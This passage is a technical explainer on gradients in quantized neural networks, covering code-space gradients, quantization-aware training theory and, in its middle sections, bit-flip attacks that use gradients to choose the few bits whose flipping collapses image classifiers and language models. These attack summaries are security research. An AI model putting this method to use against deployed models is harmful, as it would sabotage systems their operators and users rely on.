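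For a quadratic loss, the slope equals the curvature times the distance to the minimum. The condition therefore requires the minimum to be more than half a step away, since otherwise no neighbouring value is closer to it than the current one. Xu and colleagues use the borderline case to show that half the curvature times the step is the best possible threshold. If the minimum lies exactly halfway between 0 and *s*, both values have the same loss, and at each the gradient has size *Ls*/2 and the downhill direction is towards the other. A method that follows the gradient can alternate between them forever without lowering the loss. With full-precision weights, a nonzero gradient always means that some small step would lower the loss. On a grid, that step may not be available, so a large gradient at a quantized model doesn't prove that changing its codes can improve it.

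The worst-case bound uses the largest curvature anywhere along the step, so a step that fails the test may still lower the loss. Estimating *L* for every weight of a large network also takes a lot of computation. For any single step, it is simpler to make the change and measure the loss.

Steps that are safe one at a time can do harm together. Let the loss be (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1.2)², with both weights at 1 and a scale of 1. Each slope is 1.6. Lowering either weight to 0 cuts the loss from 0.64 to 0.04, but lowering both raises it to 1.44, although the gradient predicts a fall of 3.2. The full version of the bound by Xu and colleagues covers several weights. If every changed code moves one step in its downhill direction, then

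$$f(q^+) - f(q) \le \sum_{i\ \text{changed}} \left( -s_i |g_i| + \tfrac{1}{2} L_i s_i^2 \right)$$

The constants *L*ᵢ must also be large enough to cover interactions between weights. In this example, the curvature for each weight alone is 2, so a single step is safe if the gradient is above 1. The interaction raises both constants to 4 and the threshold to 2, which is above the gradient of 1.6.

The same curvature that makes a network harder to edit can make it easier to attack. In the first example, an attacker would raise the weight from 1 to 2 to increase the loss. The gradient predicts an increase of 1.2, but the actual increase is 3.2. Even moving the weight in the wrong direction, from 1 to 0, raises the loss by 0.8. If training has left a network near a minimum, most large changes to its weights make it worse, so an attacker needs the gradient mainly to find the weights that matter.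 An editor also needs the gradient to give the correct direction and step size.

### A weight gradient is not a code gradient

The gradient that backpropagation returns says how fast the loss changes per unit of weight. Someone who changes codes needs to know how much it changes per code step. With evenly spaced values, a dequantized weight is *ŵ* = *sk*, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}$$

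where *L* is once again the loss. For a weight with a scale of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, the code gradient is 0.2. Scales are positive, so this conversion never changes a sign, and every code keeps its downhill direction. What it can change is the ranking of the weights, which matters as soon as the user wants to alter only a few of them.

Wu, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, illustrate this with two weights. The first has a scale of 0.1 and a gradient of 1, and the second has a scale of 10 and a gradient of 0.6. Although the first weight has the larger gradient, lowering its code by one moves the weight by only 0.1 and the loss by 0.1, while lowering the second weight's code by one moves the weight by 10 and the loss by 6.

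Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing two directions in code space. Changing the weights in proportion to the weight gradient requires dividing by the scales, which gives code changes in the ratio of −10 to −0.06, almost all of it on the first weight. Following the code gradient gives changes in the ratio of −0.1 to −6, almost all of it on the second. For a small step of length ε in code space, the loss falls by 0.136ε in the first direction and by 6.001ε in the second, about 44 times as much.

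The factor of 44 comes from scales that differ by a factor of 100, and real scales may differ less. If the allowed values are evenly spaced, weights that share a scale aren't affected, so the distortion appears only when someone compares weights from different groups, channels or layers. The code gradient gives the largest fall in loss for a given amount of change in the codes, but someone who wants to keep the weights close to their old values would still follow the weight gradient.

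Some formats space their values unevenly, usually more densely near zero. The user then has to look up the distance to the next value, and this distance can differ between the two directions. Wu and colleagues therefore define a "code surrogate gradient", which for a single weight is

$$\nabla_k L = g \cdot s \cdot \begin{cases} c_k - c_{k-1} & \text{if } g > 0 \\ c_{k+1} - c_k & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

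Here *g* is the weight gradient and *c*ₖ is the value that code *k* stands for before scaling. Suppose the neighbouring values are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the scale is 0.4 and the weight is at the middle value. If *g* is 2, the downhill move goes to 0.2, a gap of 0.3, and the code gradient is 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. If *g* is −2, the downhill move goes to 1, a gap of 0.5, and the code gradient is −0.4. At the end of the range, where there is no further value downhill, the gap is defined as zero, so the code gradient never indicates a move that the format doesn't allow. An attacker, who wants to go uphill, would have to use the opposite gap each time.

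Wu and colleagues prove that for one-step downhill moves, this code gradient gives the exact first-order change in the loss. It corrects the units but not the finite-step error, which large scales make worse. Suppose both weights in their example had a curvature of 0.2 instead of none. Lowering the code with scale 10 would then change the loss by −6 + ½ × 0.2 × 10² = +4, while lowering the code with scale 0.1 would still reduce it by 0.099. The code gradient ranks the harmful step first because the predicted gain grows in proportion to the scale, and it leaves out the error, which grows with the square of the scale.

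The better ranking helps in a real model, though the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues built a search that uses the code gradient to sample changes to the codes and keeps those with the lowest measured loss. On the language model Llama-3.2-1B, the search selected samples guided by the code gradient 68% of the time, compared with 49% for samples guided by the weight gradient. The selected samples had almost the same mean loss, 0.2949 with the code gradient and 0.2951 with the weight gradient.

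### From codes to bits

A memory error or a deliberate attack can change a single bit of a stored code, and one bit can be worth many steps. Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts negatively. With *b* bits β₀ to β_{b−1}, each 0 or 1, the code is

$$k = -2^{b-1}\beta_{b-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{b-2} 2^i \beta_i$$

For example, the 4-bit code 3 is 0011, and turning on its top bit gives 1011, which is −8 + 3 = −5. The chain rule extends to the bits, as if they could take fractional values:

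$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i} = 2^i s\,g \quad (i < b-1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_{b-1}} = -2^{b-1} s\,g$$

All the bits of one weight share the same *s* and *g*, so their gradients differ only by fixed powers of two and a sign. The bit gradients therefore add no information about the network beyond what is in the weight gradient, and the top bit's gradient is always the largest in magnitude.

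Flipping bit *i* moves the weight by 2ⁱ*s*. The predicted effect is 2ⁱ*s*|*g*|, and the finite-step error can reach half the curvature times 4ⁱ*s*². Each step up in bit position therefore doubles the predicted effect and quadruples the possible error. In an 8-bit code, flipping the top bit moves the weight by 128 steps, so the predicted effect is 128 times as large as for the lowest bit, and the possible error is 16,384 times as large.

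The weight in the running example is 0.3, with code 3, scale 0.1 and gradient 2. Suppose its loss is 5(*w* − 0.1)², which matches that gradient at 0.3 and has a curvature of 10.

| Value of the flipped bit | New code | New weight | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| −8 (top bit) | −5 | −0.5 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

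The prediction is roughly right for the lowest bit but has the wrong sign for the top bit, where the flip with the largest predicted improvement does as much damage as any other.

### Gradients rank the bits, measured losses choose

The best-known use of this chain rule is the attack in *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), which aims to make an image classifier useless by flipping as few bits as possible. The 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-18 has 93 million bits, too many to try one by one, and relying on the gradient alone would run into the errors described above. The search therefore uses the gradient to pick candidate bits, then chooses among them by measured loss.

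Each round begins with one backward pass on a small sample of images, 256 for the ImageNet benchmark. The attacker uses the undamaged network's own outputs as targets, so the search needs no labels. In every layer, the search finds the bit with the largest gradient, flips it, measures the loss and flips it back. It then permanently applies the one flip, across all layers, that raised the loss most. The next round computes new gradients for the altered network. Each prediction therefore covers a single flip, and the search avoids adding up predictions for many flips, which can fail badly, as the example with two interacting weights showed.

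Rakin and colleagues computed the gradient at the quantized weights. They point out that this avoids the uninformative gradients that can hinder attacks on the inputs of quantized networks. Their paper uses the straight-through estimator only to train some of the models.

The median attack on ResNet-18 needed 13 bit flips to reduce its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger ResNet-50 needed 11 flips among its 204 million bits, and the older AlexNet needed 17 among its 489 million. Flipping 100 random bits of ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than 1%.

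This contrast shows that a few bits matter far more than the rest, but it doesn't show how much the gradient contributes. Only one random flip in eight changes the top bit of a weight, whereas the ranking favours top bits everywhere, and the search also measures the loss before choosing a flip. A fairer baseline, which the paper doesn't include, would draw top bits at random and keep the most damaging ones.

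The effect of a flip also depends on which layer the weight is in. On the smaller CIFAR-10 benchmark, 20 flips in the first layer of the classifier VGG16 reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues attribute this difference to errors that grow as they pass through later layers. They also varied the number of bits per weight from 4 to 8 and found no clear relation to the number of flips required. With fewer bits, flipping the top bit moves the weight by fewer steps, but each step is larger, so the weight still moves by about half of its full range.

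The method's rule for choosing bits relies too heavily on the gradient, because it flips a bit only if the gradient predicts a higher loss. In the table above, the rule would leave the top bit alone and accept the flip worth 4, although either flip would raise the loss by 1.6.

### Single flips in language models

Later work has carried the search over to language models, where the number of candidates is in the billions. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for one flip that is enough on its own. They score each weight by the gradient times the largest change that a single flip can make to it:

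$$\text{score}_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right| \cdot \max_{\text{bits}} |\Delta w_i|$$

The maximum covers only flips that keep the weight within the range of values already in its layer. The score is the size of the predicted change in the loss. It accounts for the weight's scale but ignores whether the loss is predicted to rise or fall. Near a minimum, this omission matters little because a large change to the weight in either direction tends to raise the loss.

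Because of the range limit, no flip can change a weight by more than the range of its layer, so the gradient times that range is a ceiling on the score. Guo and colleagues go through each layer's weights in descending order of gradient size and stop when the ceiling falls below the scores already on the list. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569. They then test the 100 best candidates by measuring accuracy.

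When the search was restricted to 8-bit weights, flipping a single bit pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases (seven models, each on two benchmarks). These results are the best of three runs, with accuracy measured on 100 examples. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the search found exactly two such bits in six of the models and none in the seventh. Most of these models therefore have very damaging bits, but they are rare even near the top of the ranking.

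Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested how much the highly ranked bits do on their own. They took the 64 top bits from each of five selection methods and flipped them one at a time in three language models with 8-bit weights. For the search of Rakin and colleagues, the bits fell into these groups by relative loss of accuracy on MMLU:

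| Model | Below 10% | 10% to 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 1 | 44 |

In two of the three models, more than 90% of the selected bits did little harm. The test is somewhat unfair to the method because Wang and colleagues restored the original weights after each flip, whereas the method chooses each bit for a network already damaged by its earlier flips. The middle column can also understate a complete collapse. Llama-2-7B answers 47.1% of the questions correctly before any flip, and random guessing among four answers gives 25%, so a fall to guessing counts as a relative loss of only 47%.

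The other methods' results varied just as much. AttentionBreaker, which uses an evolutionary search, chose 64 bits in each of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Flipping any one of them reduced Llama's accuracy by at least 10%, but none did so in Gemma. A method that picks sign bits without any data found only one damaging bit across the three models. A highly ranked bit is worth testing, but how much damage it does depends on the model.

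A few weights matter so much partly because of the activations they multiply. Changing a weight by Δ*w* changes its product with an activation *x* by *x*Δ*w*. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, traced several collapses of the small language model OPT-125M to single flipped bits. The affected weights all multiplied the same activation channel, number 706 in its layer, which reaches values of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2.

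The gradient reflects such outliers because, by the chain rule, the derivative for a weight contains the activation *x* as a factor, but the curvature contains *x*². All else being equal, an activation 30 times as large as its neighbours raises the predicted effect of a flip 30-fold and the possible finite-step error 900-fold. The gradient correctly ranks the weights on an outlier channel highly, but its estimates of the effect of changing them are especially poor.

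In the same experiments, random flips were usually harmless, but not always. Liu and Chen ran 500 trials on OPT-125M in which each bit of the quantized weights had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Most trials barely changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In 26 of them perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Nearly all the damage came from the few trials that hit a sensitive weight, so the typical trial is a poor measure of the risk.

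### What a search over integer codes misses

Quantized models usually also keep a few small tensors (arrays of parameters) at higher precision. In image classifiers, these include the biases, which are constants that the network adds to a layer's outputs. In language models, they include the weights that rescale activations during normalization. Compressing these tensors would save almost no memory.

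The 32-bit biases are far more sensitive to bit flips than the 8-bit weights. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in every parameter tensor of six image and audio classifiers. They measured the squared change in the logits, the scores from which the network picks its answer, and averaged it over 200 trials. This average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median weight tensor. Without the squaring, the typical change was roughly 8 to 110 times as large.

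In ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in a quantized tensor did not lower it at all. Flips in high-precision tensors also did more harm than flips in quantized weights in four language models. Across all ten models, random flips confined to the high-precision tensors reduced accuracy to chance in at least 81.5% of runs, without using any gradient. The median successful run took at most 24 flips.

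The main cause is the range of the numbers. Flipping one bit can change an 8-bit code by at most 128 steps, but flipping the top bit of a 32-bit bias changes it by 2³¹ steps. Floating-point numbers have the same weakness because some of their bits encode an exponent. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a single flip in the exponent turns a 16-bit weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A bias also affects every output of its channel for every input, whereas the effect of an ordinary weight depends on the activation it multiplies.

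For jumps this large, the gradient poorly predicts the amount of damage. Its prediction grows in proportion to the jump, without limit, but the real network clips its activations. Once the bias has pushed the channel to its highest or lowest value for every input, pushing it further has no effect. The bound on the finite-step error remains valid but is too loose to be useful.

These measurements also explain why random flips had seemed harmless. The 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six classifiers, so a random flip nearly always lands in them. Abumandour and colleagues found that up to 64 random flips left median accuracy almost unchanged in five of the six. The exception was DS-CNN, a small speech classifier that keeps 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit tensors. Random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs. The protection that earlier work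 credited to quantization therefore comes partly from having so few bits at high precision.

A search limited to the integer codes can't find any of this. When Guo and colleagues included the unquantized tensors in their search, one flip was enough in all 14 cases, up from 11. The difference was clearest for Gemma3-12B on MMLU, where no single flip among the 8-bit weights pushed accuracy below chance, but with the other tensors included, one flip took it from 73% to zero. A test that covers only the quantized weights can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. Liu and Chen's method protects only those weights, and they list normalization weights and scales among the parameters it doesn't cover.

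Scales differ from the other parameters because each one affects many weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many weights in one matrix of Llama-3-8B change when a single stored bit flips. One flip changes 1 weight without quantization, 8 with SeedLM (which regenerates weights from stored random seeds) and 70 with AWQ (a common method for compressing weights). In the most extreme scheme, Seed-Q, a simulated flip changed 16.77 million weights, or 99.99% of the matrix.

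The gradient for a scale follows from the chain rule as well. If the weights *ŵ*ᵢ = *sk*ᵢ share the scale *s*, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_i k_i\, g_i$$

With codes 3, −5 and 7 and weight gradients 2, −1 and 0.5, the products of code and gradient sum to 6 + 5 + 3.5 = 14.5, so raising the scale from 0.1 to 0.101 should raise the loss by about 0.0145. Many small gradients can add up this way, and a search that looks at one code at a time does not measure their combined effect.

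Scales are easier to edit than codes because they can usually be changed in much smaller increments. Most formats store scales as floating-point numbers, and in the common 16-bit format neighbouring values differ by at most about 0.1%. A change of that size moves even the largest 8-bit weight, with code 127, by only about an eighth of a step. The finite-step error is then small, so ordinary gradient descent works, and Wu and colleagues use it to update the scales in their method. However, changing a scale moves all the weights in its group together, in proportion to their codes. Formats that allow only powers of two as scales lose the advantage of small increments, because the smallest possible change halves or doubles every weight in the group.

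## Why biased gradients can still train a quantized network

Quantization-aware training also changes codes in whole steps, and with quantized weights it uses the same gradient as an edit to a finished model. Yet it can repair models that plain rounding ruins. It has two advantages over a single edit: many small updates accumulate in the latent weights before a code changes, and training recomputes the gradient after every change.

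### Small updates that add up

With plain gradient descent, a latent weight equals its starting value minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far, so its code depends on many batches of data. Suppose a weight's gradient is 6 on half of the batches and −2 on the other half, for an average of 2. Editing the code based on a single batch would move it in the wrong direction half the time. With a learning rate of 0.001, the latent weight falls by an average of 0.05 over 25 batches, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it almost always moves in the right direction.

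Accumulating small updates also lets weights change one at a time. Let the loss be (*m* − 0.4)², where *m* is the average of ten codes that can each be 0 or 1, and let the latent weights be 0.31, 0.33, and so on up to 0.49. Rounding to the nearest value sets every code to 0, for a loss of 0.16. All ten gradients are −0.08, so an editor who follows them all at once raises every code to 1, and the loss grows to 0.36. Training with a learning rate of 0.1 raises each latent weight by only 0.008 in the first step. The highest weight crosses 0.5 first, which shrinks all the gradients to −0.06. After three more weights cross, *m* is 0.4 and the loss and gradients are zero.

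This only works if the latent weights can store small changes. Xu and colleagues kept them in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and found that late in training the codes almost stopped changing. Many updates had become smaller than half the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers, so adding them left the weights unchanged after rounding. The problem disappeared with 32-bit latent weights.

### How often a code changes

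Xu and colleagues describe this process with a simple probability model. Each code corresponds to a cell, the interval of latent values that round to it, and the width of the cell is the scale *s*. Suppose that a latent weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell. An update of size η|*u*|, where *u* is the gradient or whatever the optimizer makes of it, changes the code only if the weight started within that distance of the boundary ahead. The probability is therefore

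$$p = \frac{\eta |u|}{s}$$

provided that the update is smaller than the cell. When the code does change, the dequantized weight moves by *s*, so on average it moves by *ps* = η|*u*|. That is exactly how far an ordinary weight would move, and the gradient therefore predicts the same average fall in the loss as in full-precision training.

The curvature penalty behaves differently. A jump of size *s* can cost up to ½*Ls*², where *L* is the largest curvature, and it happens with probability *p*. For one weight with gradient *g*, this gives

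$$\mathbb{E}[\text{change in loss}] \;\le\; -\eta\, g u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\, L s |u|$$

Without rounding, the penalty would be ½*L*η²*u*², which shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Here it shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, because a lower rate makes jumps rarer but no smaller. For a weight with gradient 2, scale 0.1 and curvature 10, updated by plain gradient descent:

| Learning rate | Chance that the code changes | Predicted fall in loss | Penalty with rounding | Penalty without rounding |
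|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

With rounding, the penalty stays at a quarter of the predicted fall no matter how low the learning rate is. When *u* = *g*, the learning rate cancels, and the bound guarantees an expected fall only if |*g*| exceeds ½*Ls*. A single deliberate step has the same threshold, so latent weights do not make an individual jump any safer.

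A low learning rate reduces the harm from weights jumping at the same time. In the earlier example with loss (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1.2)² and both weights at 1, lowering one weight to 0 reduces the loss, but lowering both increases it. If each weight drops independently with probability *p*, the expected change in the loss is −1.2*p* + 2*p*², which is +0.8 when *p* = 1 but −0.1 when *p* = 0.1. The harmful 2*p*² term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and once one weight has dropped, the next gradient no longer pushes the other down.

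The assumption that a weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell holds up well on fine grids, where the density of the weights hardly varies within a cell. In the pretrained language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Xu and colleagues found nearly uniform positions at 3, 4 and 8 bits. Their 2-bit quantizer has only the codes −1, 0 and 1, and the weights in the middle cell cluster around zero, so fewer of them lie near a boundary. With 32-bit latent weights, the codes changed about as often as predicted or modestly more often at 4 and 8 bits, and less often than predicted at 2 bits. But even when the average rate matches the prediction, some weights can be crossing the same boundary repeatedly.

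### A weight that never settles

If a single weight *q* must be 0 or 1 and the loss is (*q* − 0.4)², the better code is 0, with a loss of 0.16 against 0.36. However, the gradient is −0.8 at 0 and 1.2 at 1, so training pushes the latent weight up whenever the code is 0 and down whenever it is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a latent weight that starts at 0.45 moves to 0.53, 0.41, 0.49, 0.57 and back to 0.45. It repeats this cycle forever, and the code is 1 in two of every five steps.

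The 40% follows from a balance. If π is the share of time spent at code 1, the upward and downward movements cancel when

$$1.2\,\pi = 0.8\,(1-\pi)$$

which gives π = 0.4. The average code is then 0.4, exactly the best value for an unrounded weight. The average loss, however, is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is worse than leaving the code at 0. A lower learning rate keeps the latent weight closer to 0.5 but doesn't change the 40%, so someone who stops training at a random moment has a 40% chance of storing the worse code.

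Xu and colleagues point out that a weight stays longest where its gradient is weakest. With a quadratic loss, the gradient is weakest at the better code, but this isn't guaranteed for other losses. *ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) gives a one-dimensional example with a simple convex loss in which straight-through training fails to find the better of the values −1 and 1. The gradients at those two points don't determine how the loss changes between them.

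The same leftover error appears in models with many weights. Ichikawa and colleagues calculated it for their linear regression model in the limit of a very low learning rate. If the best value lies a fraction *p* of the way between two allowed values that are Δ apart, quantizing the weights adds

$$\sigma^2 \Delta^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

to the error, where σ² is the average squared value of a quantized input. For *p* = 0.4 and Δ = 1, this is 0.24σ², matching the example. Always choosing the nearer value would add only 0.16σ². Their inputs are independent, so errors in different weights can't offset each other as the ten codes did above. In real networks, where inputs are correlated, a mixture of codes can be better than rounding every weight to the nearest value.

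By the formula, a finer grid should help, but narrowing the range to get one can make training worse. In Ichikawa and colleagues' simulations with 3-bit weights, a range of ±0.25 slowed learning and left a larger final error than wider ranges, because it was too small for the true weights. Quantizing the inputs also raised the final error, and at 3 bits the error moved up and down before settling. But without regularization, training with quantized inputs is stable for learning rates below 2/σ², so a quantizer that reduces σ² below its unquantized value of 1 allows a higher rate than ordinary regression does.

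### A push back towards low loss

Oscillation happens when no allowed value is good enough to make the gradient vanish. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, study the more favourable case in which a good allowed value exists but rounding misses it. They picture full-precision training as following a river, a path of low loss. The river runs through a basin, where moving sideways barely changes the loss. Beyond the basin's edge, the loss rises steeply.

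Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, which quantization rounds to a whole number, and its loss is 5 · max(|*w*| − 0.6, 0)², which is zero between −0.6 and 0.6. When *w* is 0.55, the loss and gradient are both zero, so more full-precision training changes nothing. But 0.55 rounds to 1, where the loss is 0.8 and the gradient is 4. Quantization-aware training with a learning rate of 0.01 applies that gradient to the latent weight, which falls to 0.51 and then to 0.47. The weight now rounds to 0, where the loss and gradient are both zero, so training stops.

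Post-training methods that use the curvature at the original weight to estimate the damage can miss this problem, because the curvature at 0.55 is also zero. Li and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which such a method picks a point outside the basin even though a nearby grid point lies inside it. The resulting gap in loss grows in proportion to the steepness of the wall.

Their main theorem gives a time limit for the recovery. It is easiest to read for a straight river with a basin that is equally wide in every direction. Let *R* be the radius of the basin, ρ the farthest that rounding can move the whole weight vector, *G* the largest length of the gradient, and *c* the smallest outward slope beyond the edge. The theorem requires *R* > 2ρ*G*/*c* and a low enough learning rate. If the latent weights start inside the basin, at a distance *d* from the river, and their rounded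 version lies outside, then the rounded weights enter the basin after at most

$$1 + \frac{d^2 - (R - 2\rho)^2}{\eta\,(cR - 2\rho G)}$$

steps. With *R* = 1, *c* = 1, *G* = 2, *d* = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, the highest permitted learning rate is 0.05, and training needs at most 9 steps. If ρ is 0.2, the highest permitted rate falls to 0.025 and the limit rises to 109 steps. At 0.25 the guarantee disappears.

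These conditions exclude the worst failures, where the basin is so narrow that rounding moves even a model at its centre outside. Since *G* is at least as large as *c*, the theorem requires rounding to move the weights by less than half the basin's radius, so the rounded weights can land outside only if the latent weights start in the outer half of the basin. Recovery is still possible when the conditions fail, as in the one-weight example, where rounding can move the weight by 0.5 and the basin's radius is only about 0.6.

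Li and colleagues compared quantization-aware training with the same amount of extra full-precision training followed by rounding, using similarly calibrated grids for both. They rounded the ResNet classifiers with AdaRound and the small vision transformer DeiT-Tiny with GPTQ, which corrects errors layer by layer.

| Network and dataset | Weight bits | Quantization-aware training | Extra full-precision training, then rounding |
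|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 87.92% | 84.51% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 91.19% | 91.08% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 91.75% | 91.87% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 90.50% | 89.07% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 92.80% | 93.04% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 93.42% | 93.46% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 3 | 66.60% | 56.73% |

The ResNet figures are averages of five runs, while the last entry for DeiT-Tiny comes from one. Without any extra training, GPTQ left DeiT-Tiny at 56.78%, so more full-precision training didn't help. These results are good evidence that quantization-aware training does more than add training time, and that its advantage is largest on coarse grids. They are weaker evidence for the basin, since any explanation in which training responds to the rounded model's loss predicts the same pattern.

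Plots of the loss along chosen directions show a flat region with steep sides, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that such slices can't verify the shape in all dimensions. They also report that, in a language model with 213 million parameters, quantization-aware training and GPTQ moved the weights in directions 92 degrees apart. This angle is weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

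### When the latent weights get worse

The basin account suggests that the latent weights and their rounded version end up close together in a region of low loss. All three of its authors also worked on the later paper by Xu and colleagues, which reports runs on Qwen-2.5-0.5B where this doesn't happen. The losses before and after training were:

| Weight bits | Stored model, before | Stored model, after | Latent weights, before | Latent weights, after |
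|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.75 | 5.92 | 2.99 | 26.68 |
| 4 | 3.68 | 3.23 | 2.99 | 3.47 |

A model that gave equal probability to each of its roughly 150,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12. Training at 2 bits therefore made the latent weights, which started out good, far worse than uniform guessing, while the stored model improved greatly. The stored model was still poor, partly because the grid had only three values and one scale per output channel. After training, the loss surface was flatter around the stored weights than around the latent ones.

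At 4 bits, the two losses stay close enough for the basin picture to be plausible, but at 2 bits it doesn't describe the latent weights. The 2-bit run doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a coarse grid probably violates the theorem's assumptions. It does show that training can succeed even when the latent loss is high enough to suggest that it failed.

An older interpretation of the straight-through estimator makes this less surprising. Li and colleagues summarize work relating the estimator to dual averaging, an optimization method that keeps a running sum of gradients and computes the current weights from that sum. In this interpretation, the latent weights are the running sum, and rounding converts them into the current weights. Training never evaluates the network at the latent weights, so nothing keeps the loss at those weights low.

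The conversion rule can also be softer than rounding. A proximal step replaces a weight *w* with the value *v* that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-w)^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

where *R* is a penalty for being away from the allowed values and λ sets its strength. If *R* is the distance to the nearest allowed value, the step moves the weight towards that value by λ, or all the way if it is closer than that. With allowed values 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.33 for λ = 0.01 and 0.30 for λ = 0.04. Once λ reaches 0.05, every weight within the range lands on an allowed value, and the proximal step is ordinary rounding. A 2025 method called PARQ uses penalties made of straight-line pieces, and its authors showed that the straight-through estimator appears as a limiting case.

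ProxQuant, by Bai and colleagues, applies such steps between gradient updates but computes the gradient at the full-precision weights. They report better results than earlier methods for binary weights and similar results for more bits. A quantized network can therefore be trained without computing the gradient at the rounded weights, though using the rounded weights evaluates the stored model directly from the first step.

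### Does the choice of surrogate matter?

Many researchers have tried to improve the straight-through estimator by replacing its constant derivative with the derivative of a function that more closely resembles rounding. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro et al., 2024) argues that, for weights, this replacement makes almost no difference once the user adjusts the learning rate and the initial weights.

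A surrogate derivative *h*(*w*) multiplies the gradient *g* of a latent weight, so each update is −η*g* *h*(*w*). This changes how fast the weight moves through different parts of its cell. We can stretch the cell where the weight moves slowly and compress it where the weight moves fast, so that in the new coordinate *M*(*w*) the speed no longer depends on the position:

$$M'(w) = \frac{\alpha}{h(w)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{s}{\int_{\text{cell}} dw / h(w)}$$

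To first order, an update changes *M* by −ηα*g*, which is a plain straight-through update with learning rate αη. The factor α makes the stretched cell as wide as the original, so the boundaries stay in place and both networks change their codes at nearly the same time.

For example, suppose a cell has width 1, and *h* is 0.5 in the middle half and 1.5 in the two outer quarters. With a steady update of 0.01 before multiplication by *h*, a weight needs about 17 steps for each outer quarter and 100 for the middle, or 133 in total. The integral is 1.33, so α = 0.75, and the plain estimator with updates of 0.0075 also needs 133 steps. (The theorem requires *h* to change gradually, but the jumps keep the arithmetic simple.)

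The Adam optimizer needs no adjustment because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If the latent weight moves slowly, *h* is nearly the same for all of those gradients and cancels in the division.

Schoenbauer and colleagues tested this on ResNet50 with 2-bit weights and ordinary activations. With stochastic gradient descent, validation accuracy on ImageNet was 69.83% for the plain estimator and 68.77% for a custom one based on tanh curves. With Adam, it was 70.01% and 69.37%. The final codes agreed for only 69% of the weights with stochastic gradient descent and 72% with Adam, but even two runs that both used the custom estimator, with learning rates 1% apart, agreed for only 76% with either optimizer. Leaving out the adjustments to the plain estimator reduced the agreement only from 68.94% to 67.53%. The ResNet50 results therefore support the practical claim,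 that the choice of surrogate matters little, more strongly than they support the precise correspondence. On a small network trained on MNIST, the adjusted networks agreed on 98% of their codes.

The proof requires a low learning rate and a surrogate derivative that is positive, changes gradually and has the same shape in every cell. If the derivative is zero outside some range, the clipped straight-through estimator replaces the plain one. Most importantly, the result covers only quantized weights, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which the surrogate for quantized activations made a large difference.

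Schoenbauer and colleagues offer several explanations for the gains that many papers report from custom estimators. Most of these papers also changed other parts of training, some of the gains may come from activations, and some of the learning rates may have been too high for the equivalence to hold. A custom surrogate may also have accidentally produced a better effective initialization or learning rate, which would be a real gain but one the plain estimator could match.

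The argument does not apply to some methods. One by Lee, Kim and Ham, described by Xu and colleagues, rescales each update according to both the weight's position in its cell and the sign of its gradient. The weight's speed at a given position then depends on which way it is moving, so no single stretching of the cell can remove the difference.

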